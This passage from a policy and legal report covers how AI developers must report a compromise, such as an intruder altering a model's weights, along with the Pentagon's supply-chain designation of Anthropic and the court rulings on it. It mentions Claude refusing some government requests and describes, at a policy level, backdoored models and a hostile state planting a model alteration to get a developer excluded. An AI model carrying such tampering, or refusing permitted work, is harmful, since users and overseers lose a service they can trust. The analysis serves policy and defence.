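Patients need to be warned before anyone else, but most of these laws require reports only to officials or investors. The Cyber Resilience Act requires the developer to inform affected users, but sets no deadline in hours. California requires companies to notify customers of data breaches, and to send the attorney general a sample notice if more than 500 residents are affected. However, FindLaw's text of the statute defines a breach as someone acquiring data. An American patient who received altered advice but whose data nobody took would have to rely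 on the ordinary legal duty to warn people of a known danger.

### When the government asks for silence

Suppose that on Wednesday an FBI agent asks the developer to say nothing for a month, because the bureau is watching the same group break into other companies. A public announcement might make the hackers change their methods.

Only the US Attorney General, not the agent, can suspend the SEC's deadline, by telling the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last up to 30 days. The Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 days if the risk continues, and by up to 60 more in extraordinary national security cases. The Justice Department considers whether disclosure itself would be dangerous, so a very serious attack may not qualify if disclosing it would do no harm.

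The Justice Department twice approved such a delay for AT&T, which learned in April 2024 that hackers had copied call and text records covering nearly all its mobile customers. AT&T told the public on 12 July, 84 days after it found out. It didn't blame a foreign government, so a company can qualify for the exception without doing so.

A delay under the SEC's rule doesn't affect the other deadlines. SB 53 and the RAISE Act have no similar exception, though both keep incident reports out of public records. SB 53 doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. A confidentiality clause in a Pentagon contract might therefore override California's deadline, at least for an incident involving that contract. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the national team that receives a report can, for security reasons, delay sharing it with other countries, but the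 developer must still file it.

The FBI's request only partly conflicts with the patients' need for a warning. The pharmacy can announce that its chatbot gave dangerous advice between certain dates and tell people to speak to a pharmacist, without mentioning hackers. The intruder will probably notice that the developer has restored the old weights even if the announcement leaves this out, so hiding the repair would help the FBI little.

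### OpenAI's breach in 2023

OpenAI didn't announce an earlier breach. In July 2024, the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into the company's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details of its AI designs from a forum where employees discussed their work. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models.

Executives told employees and the board that April, but not the public or the FBI. According to the newspaper's sources, they saw no need for an announcement because the hacker hadn't taken information about customers or partners. They also didn't consider the breach a threat to national security, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, an OpenAI employee, wrote to the board afterwards that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other adversaries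 from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later fired him and disputed his account of both its security and his dismissal.

Most of the rules above wouldn't require OpenAI to report the same breach today. The hacker didn't access the weights or injure anyone, so neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act would apply, and Anthropic's proposal wouldn't cover the breach either. The SEC's rule doesn't apply to private companies. The EU code might cover it as a serious cybersecurity breach, but the code mainly concerns harm involving a model. CIRCIA's draft rule is the most likely to apply, if it covered OpenAI and the loss of secrets was substantial.

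OpenAI's reasoning also raises the question of whether developers should have to report only attacks by states. None of the laws in the first table has this limit. A state-only rule would produce fewer reports, and a government might reasonably care more about a Chinese intelligence operation than about an attack by a teenager acting alone.

Reporting deadlines expire long before most attributions are ready. Suppose developers suffer 20 serious state-linked intrusions and recognise half of them as state-linked within three days. If they had to file a 72-hour report only when they suspected a state, the government would hear about 10 of the 20 in time. These numbers are invented, but the real share recognised that quickly could easily be lower. Hugging Face didn't know who had attacked it when it announced its breach, and the attack turned out to come from a company's own test.

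Requiring developers to report only state-linked compromises would also discourage them from investigating who was responsible. Their insurance policies may already give them a reason to avoid naming a state, and this rule would add another. OpenAI's belief about its hacker may have been right, but no government agency had a chance to check it. A private thief can also sell stolen designs to a state.

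The duty to report would be better based on what the intruder reached or changed. Developers could choose whether to name the suspected attacker in the first report, stating how confident they are, and officials could use that to decide who else should see the report and how urgently.

### Voluntary sharing

A mandatory report describes a compromise that has already happened. Developers also want to learn of attacks on their rivals early enough to prevent similar attacks on themselves. In other industries, competitors exchange such warnings through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), and banks have had one since 1999.

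In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. Banerjee and Aarne were still recommending one in 2026, but they objected to the plan's design because the centre would serve power companies, hospitals and other critical industries that use AI, and not the companies that build it. Their version would include the five leading American developers, the big cloud companies and agencies such as the NSA and FBI. Agencies would share warnings about unknown software flaws and ongoing operations, along with their evidence on who was behind earlier attacks. Companies would contribute incident reports and details of new attack methods.

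That exchange could also help developers work out who was responsible. If three developers found the same malware in one month, they could compare server addresses instead of each guessing from its own logs.

Developers already share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members signed an agreement to do so. Banerjee and Aarne point out that the government isn't part of this agreement and that companies lack the legal protection they would need to share their most sensitive information. Competitors who exchange confidential information can face an antitrust case. A 2015 American law protects the sharing of ordinary cyber threat information, such as a malicious server's address, but Congress let it lapse in October 2025 and then renewed it for short periods. Even when in force, the law might not cover a description of poisoned training data. Banerjee and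 Aarne want the department to state explicitly that companies can safely share information about attacks like this.

Anthropic's June framework would add channels for developers to warn the government and each other about distillation. This would help victims recognise fake accounts that target more than one of them, but it would also involve several large companies agreeing on which customers to suspect, a kind of cooperation that raises antitrust concerns.

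### Whether reports feed lawsuits

Developers' lawyers worry that an honest report will be used as evidence against the developer in a lawsuit. If a woman took the wrong painkiller because of the compromised service's advice, the developer's account of how the intruder got in could help her sue, especially if the developer admits that one employee could edit the prompt without anyone else's approval.

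The state laws address only part of this concern. Their exemptions from public-records laws stop journalists and competitors from obtaining a report through a records request, but don't expressly bar a court from ordering the developer to hand over its own copy. The RAISE Act rules out private lawsuits for breaking the Act itself, and it preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else, such as a foreign state, caused the harm. In Europe, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission doesn't treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will hold in practice.

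CIRCIA gives reports the strongest protection. Nobody may use a report, or documents written solely to prepare it, as evidence in court. An injured person can still use the underlying logs and emails to prove what happened. States could copy this rule and would probably get more candid reports, because without it a developer's lawyers have good reason to make reports as short and vague as the law permits.

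Staying silent about a compromise also carries legal risks. Hackers took data on 57 million Uber passengers and drivers in 2016, and the company paid them $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. Uber later paid $148 million to American states, and in 2022 a jury convicted its security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal inquiry and concealing a crime. Companies can also be fined for vague reports. In 2024 the SEC fined four companies for playing down how the SolarWinds hackers had affected them. Unisys paid the largest penalty, $4 million, after describing the risk of an intrusion as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions.

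## National security law and AI suppliers

If the developer with the altered weights sells to the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, it could lose that business even if it files all its reports on time. The department can stop buying from a supplier for ordinary commercial reasons. It can also declare the supplier a supply-chain risk, which keeps the supplier's products out of military systems, including those built by other contractors. The department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 over a contract dispute that did not involve foreign hacking.

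### Two powers with different wording

Two statutes give the Pentagon this power. Congress passed the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 because it worried that the global trade in computer equipment exposed military systems to attack. The second, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and applies across the federal government.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
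|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | The head of any executive agency |
| Whose actions create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| With what result | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" its use | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" its use |
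| What it protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence or weapons | Information technology that agencies buy, and the data on it |
| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures aren't reasonably available | The same |
| Warning to the supplier | None in the statute, but Congress must receive a discussion of the alternatives considered | Notice and a chance to respond before exclusion, unless the matter is urgent |
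| Where the supplier can sue | A federal district court | Only the federal appeals court in Washington, within 60 days |

"An adversary" suggests an enemy, such as a foreign intelligence service, while "any person" could include the supplier itself. The contract clause for the older power, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), also lets the government consider secret intelligence about a supplier.

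### The contract dispute

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it for top-secret work, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms allowed offensive cyber operations but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could choose and fire at a target.

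That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two bans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law wasn't written with the surveillance that AI makes possible in mind. It offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. The first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second as essential to it. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

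The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced on X that no military contractor could do business with the company, a ban the government later conceded had no basis in law. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract, set out the formal case in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. Hegseth designated Anthropic under both statutes on 3 March. The Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude. On 4 March, Michael told Anthropic in an email about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here."

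Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Over a hundred business customers had contacted it with worries about the designation.

### The district court's ruling for Anthropic

Anthropic had to file two lawsuits because, as the law firm Jones Walker explains, challenges under the 2018 act go directly to the appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. Its challenges involving the older statute and the orders posted online went to Judge Rita Lin in California. Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on 27 August.

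She held that an adversary under the older statute is someone who might commit covert sabotage, and that a company doesn't become one by insisting openly on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond before punishing it.

The Pentagon had also skipped its own safeguards. Its rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, whose job is research and engineering. The letters to Congress didn't discuss any alternative to exclusion.

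The government's account of the danger also changed. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. A week later, he wrote only about the risk from new versions of Claude. Anthropic had presented evidence, which the government didn't rebut, that it can't see, change or switch off a copy of Claude on a military system.

Neither this case nor the one in Washington produced a finding that a foreign state had compromised Claude. The Pentagon said it was auditing Anthropic's technology for malicious or accidental intrusions but didn't claim to have found any wrongdoing. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier by ordinary means.

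### The D.C. Circuit's ruling against Anthropic

The D.C. Circuit was more deferential from the start. On 8 April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. The judges compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. They heard the case in May. On 3 June the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision, three months after making it, and Anthropic filed a second petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*).

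In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit rejected both petitions on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a risk. He wrote that the restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation overseas had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed.

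Lin had considered similar episodes and gave them little weight. In one, the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked to fix the problem. In another, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but the company took no action, and its chief executive told the Pentagon that it had no objection.

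*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), published by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, explains the majority's reading of the statute. The two judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading, neither word requires a bad motive, and what mattered was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

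The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It found that the Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic of the exclusion and then given it a fair chance to object. It held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI regulation. Lin had reached the opposite conclusion about the motive from much the same events.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the 2018 act to stop "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". She warned that the majority's definition would cover any contractor willing and able to enforce limits on its product that the Pentagon considers unreasonable. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of maliciousness, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

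The two courts interpret "supply-chain risk" under different statutes, so their readings can both be valid. In practice, the Pentagon needs only one valid designation to exclude Claude.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably grant it. He pointed out that the court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

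### How much control a developer has over its model

The two courts emphasised different kinds of control. Anthropic has almost no control over Claude once it is running on a military network. The Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. Even the two bans are only contractual promises that Anthropic has no technical way to enforce.

Before delivery, however, Anthropic has a great deal of control over Claude. It trains Claude to follow written principles, which it calls a constitution, and to refuse tasks such as making biological weapons. The majority relied on this kind of control, and its concern is reasonable, because an officer who needs an answer during an operation is no better off if Claude refuses on principle than if a saboteur caused the refusal.

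Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Training therefore can't explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic. The contract dispute can explain it, but both sides know when a company refuses to sign a contract, and the Pentagon can respond by buying a different product.

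Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words describe a different threat. The text supports each side on a different point. Congress wrote "any person" eight years after it wrote "an adversary", which shows that the source of the risk needn't be a foreign enemy but is little evidence of whether the act must be hostile. "Manipulate" comes at the end of a list that starts with sabotage, and people usually read a general word at the end of a list in light of the words before it. Henderson's reading therefore fits the list better, although the majority can reply that Congress wrote "maliciously" beside only one item.

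### When the developer is the victim

Suppose a developer has accepted every term the Pentagon wanted, and a foreign intelligence service then breaks in and alters the weights of its main model. Could the Pentagon exclude the developer under the same wording?

The government could exclude a developer whose service a foreign state had compromised more easily than it excluded Anthropic. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage the product, which includes an intruder. The older statute covers the risk from an adversary, and a hostile intelligence service is clearly one. Neither definition requires the supplier to be at fault. Even Henderson's narrower reading wouldn't help the developer, because this time somebody did commit a subversive act by deception.

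The government would need to prove much less to act under either statute than the developer would need to prove to support a public accusation. Both statutes concern what somebody *may* do, so the Pentagon wouldn't have to show that the tampering caused harm, that a state was responsible, or that anyone meant to hurt the company. It might not even need a break-in, since Anthropic admits that no leading developer is secure against the most capable state hackers. The definition in the 2018 act, read literally, could then cover every leading developer, and the required findings would be the only real limit on the power.

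The developer would therefore do better to dispute those findings than to argue that it was innocent. It could contest several points:

- **Whether the risk remains.** The developer could show that it has restored clean weights, closed the intruder's way in and let an outside assessor check both.
- **Which copies are affected.** If the intruder changed the developer's own servers in January, a copy that the Pentagon installed the previous October may be untouched. A checksum could show whether that copy still matches the version the Pentagon tested.
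- **Whether something milder would work.** The Pentagon could remove one version, retest the next, or run the model on an isolated network.
- **Whether the matter was urgent.** If the Pentagon had known about the intrusion for two months, it would struggle to explain why it couldn't spare two weeks for a reply.

The last argument weakened in September, when the D.C. Circuit accepted notice that came after the exclusion. Secret evidence is another obstacle. If the Pentagon limits disclosure under the older statute, a supplier can't challenge the exclusion through the usual process for disputing federal contracts. The developer might then know that intelligence officers suspect a second backdoor but not where to look for it.

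The incident reports a developer files could also become evidence for excluding it as a supplier, which gives its lawyers another reason to keep the reports vague.

### The export controls of June 2026

In addition to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic, the US government placed export controls on the company's models in June 2026. Those controls have since ended.

Export controls restrict what a company may send or sell abroad, whoever the buyer is, while a supply-chain designation under procurement law restricts what the government and its contractors buy. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular technology, sometimes through a letter to one company that takes effect immediately. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee inside the United States can also count as an export. American law exempts most export-control decisions from the ordinary court review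 that Anthropic relied on in California.

To a foreign customer, losing access to a model because of such a control may look like the result of a successful attack, since the service stops working either way. The control isn't a compromise, but it can cause some of the same commercial damage, because a hospital or bank abroad that has lost a service once will want a second supplier. A developer that later blames a foreign state for lost customers would have to exclude the losses its own government caused.

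### Three bills in Congress

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of AI models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | Main difference from the others | What it could add after a compromise |
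|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | An agency with the expertise to evaluate a suspect model |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | An approved version to compare with the running one |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties | Officials who may already know the developer's systems |

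The last column is an inference from what each proposal would set up. Approval before release does little against tampering unless somebody later checks that the approved model is still the one running. A regulator could easily solve this by keeping a checksum of each model it approves.

The evaluators proposed in the SAFE AI draft would be best placed to judge a developer's claim of sabotage if their duties covered security records as well as the model's behaviour. If an intruder alters a model and it then injures somebody, a court applying the draft's liability rule would have to decide whether the action was "unintended", since the developer didn't intend the injury but the intruder may have. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to start. A sponsor will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends in January 2027.

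### High-risk suppliers in Europe and Britain

The European Union's approach to risky suppliers began with mobile networks. Under guidance agreed in 2020, member states assess each supplier of 5G equipment and restrict the high-risk ones. They consider how likely a non-EU government is to interfere with the supplier, for example through laws or ownership, and how good the supplier's security is. In 2023 the European Commission judged that the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE posed materially higher risks than other suppliers. Many countries were slow to act, and in January 2026 the Commission proposed a law that would make such restrictions compulsory and extend them to other critical sectors.

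The European test depends mainly on who could give the supplier orders. An American AI developer that Chinese spies had hacked would count as careless at worst, unless Europeans began to see American control as a danger in itself. The export controls of June 2026 gave them a reason to consider that view.

Britain has a similar power over telecoms and used it in 2022 to order network operators to remove Huawei from 5G by the end of 2027. For government contracts in general, its Procurement Act 2023 lets officials exclude a supplier that "poses a threat to the national security of the United Kingdom". Those words are as broad as "any person", and they don't require bad intent either. But the supplier can normally present evidence first, including evidence that it has fixed the problem. Before adding a supplier to the national debarment list, which warns all public bodies about it, a minister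 must give the supplier notice and eight working days to go to court.

### Speed or proof

The best argument for a broad, fast power is that a backdoor can cause damage while lawyers are still corresponding. The government may know about it from an informant who could be killed if exposed, and the attack may happen before officials are certain of the threat. Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first, as when the government freezes a suspected terrorist group's money before the group can move it.

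Waiting for a reply can be compared with acting at once. Let q be the chance that the product really is dangerous, D the damage it would do each day, t the number of days' notice, r the chance that the supplier's reply would expose a mistaken exclusion, and W the cost of such a mistake. Giving notice first is worthwhile if

(1 − q) × r × W > q × D × t.

Suppose, using invented figures, that q is 0.1, D is $20 million, t is 30, r is 0.3 and W is $2 billion. Notice prevents an expected $540 million of mistaken harm at an expected cost of $60 million. If the evidence is much stronger and q is 0.7, notice prevents only $180 million of expected harm and costs an expected $420 million, so the government should act before giving notice.

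An agency can also reduce D without designating anyone, by switching the model off while it waits for the reply. Lin noted that the Pentagon could have stopped using Claude through ordinary purchasing decisions. The Pentagon argued that this wouldn't address Claude's use in other contractors' products, though Michael's memorandum hadn't mentioned that problem. The concern is fair after real tampering, but a short ban that covered subcontractors would address it.

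According to Lin's order, the D.C. Circuit held in 2026 that the government should have warned Hesai, a Chinese company, and let it respond before designating it a "Chinese military company". The court left the designation in place while the government corrected the mistake. That case arose under a different law, but it shows that a court can require notice and a chance to respond without forcing the military to take the risk in the meantime.

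Requiring evidence also protects the government from its own errors. Hugging Face itself guessed wrongly at first about who had broken into it, and an agency that excluded a supplier at the time because it guessed that a foreign state was involved could easily have been wrong too. Letting the supplier contest the evidence is one of the few ways to discover such a mistake while it can still be corrected. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that the ruling may also make contractors more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon. Some of those disputes could be about security flaws that other customers need to know about.

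If the US government can exclude AI suppliers too easily, a hostile state could exploit that power. An intruder could try to ruin a developer by altering one model and letting investigators find the change, so that the government cuts off the developer's federal business. This would not require injuring anyone or starting a scandal. Officials can make the tactic less rewarding by removing the altered model at once and deciding whether to exclude the company only after it has replied.
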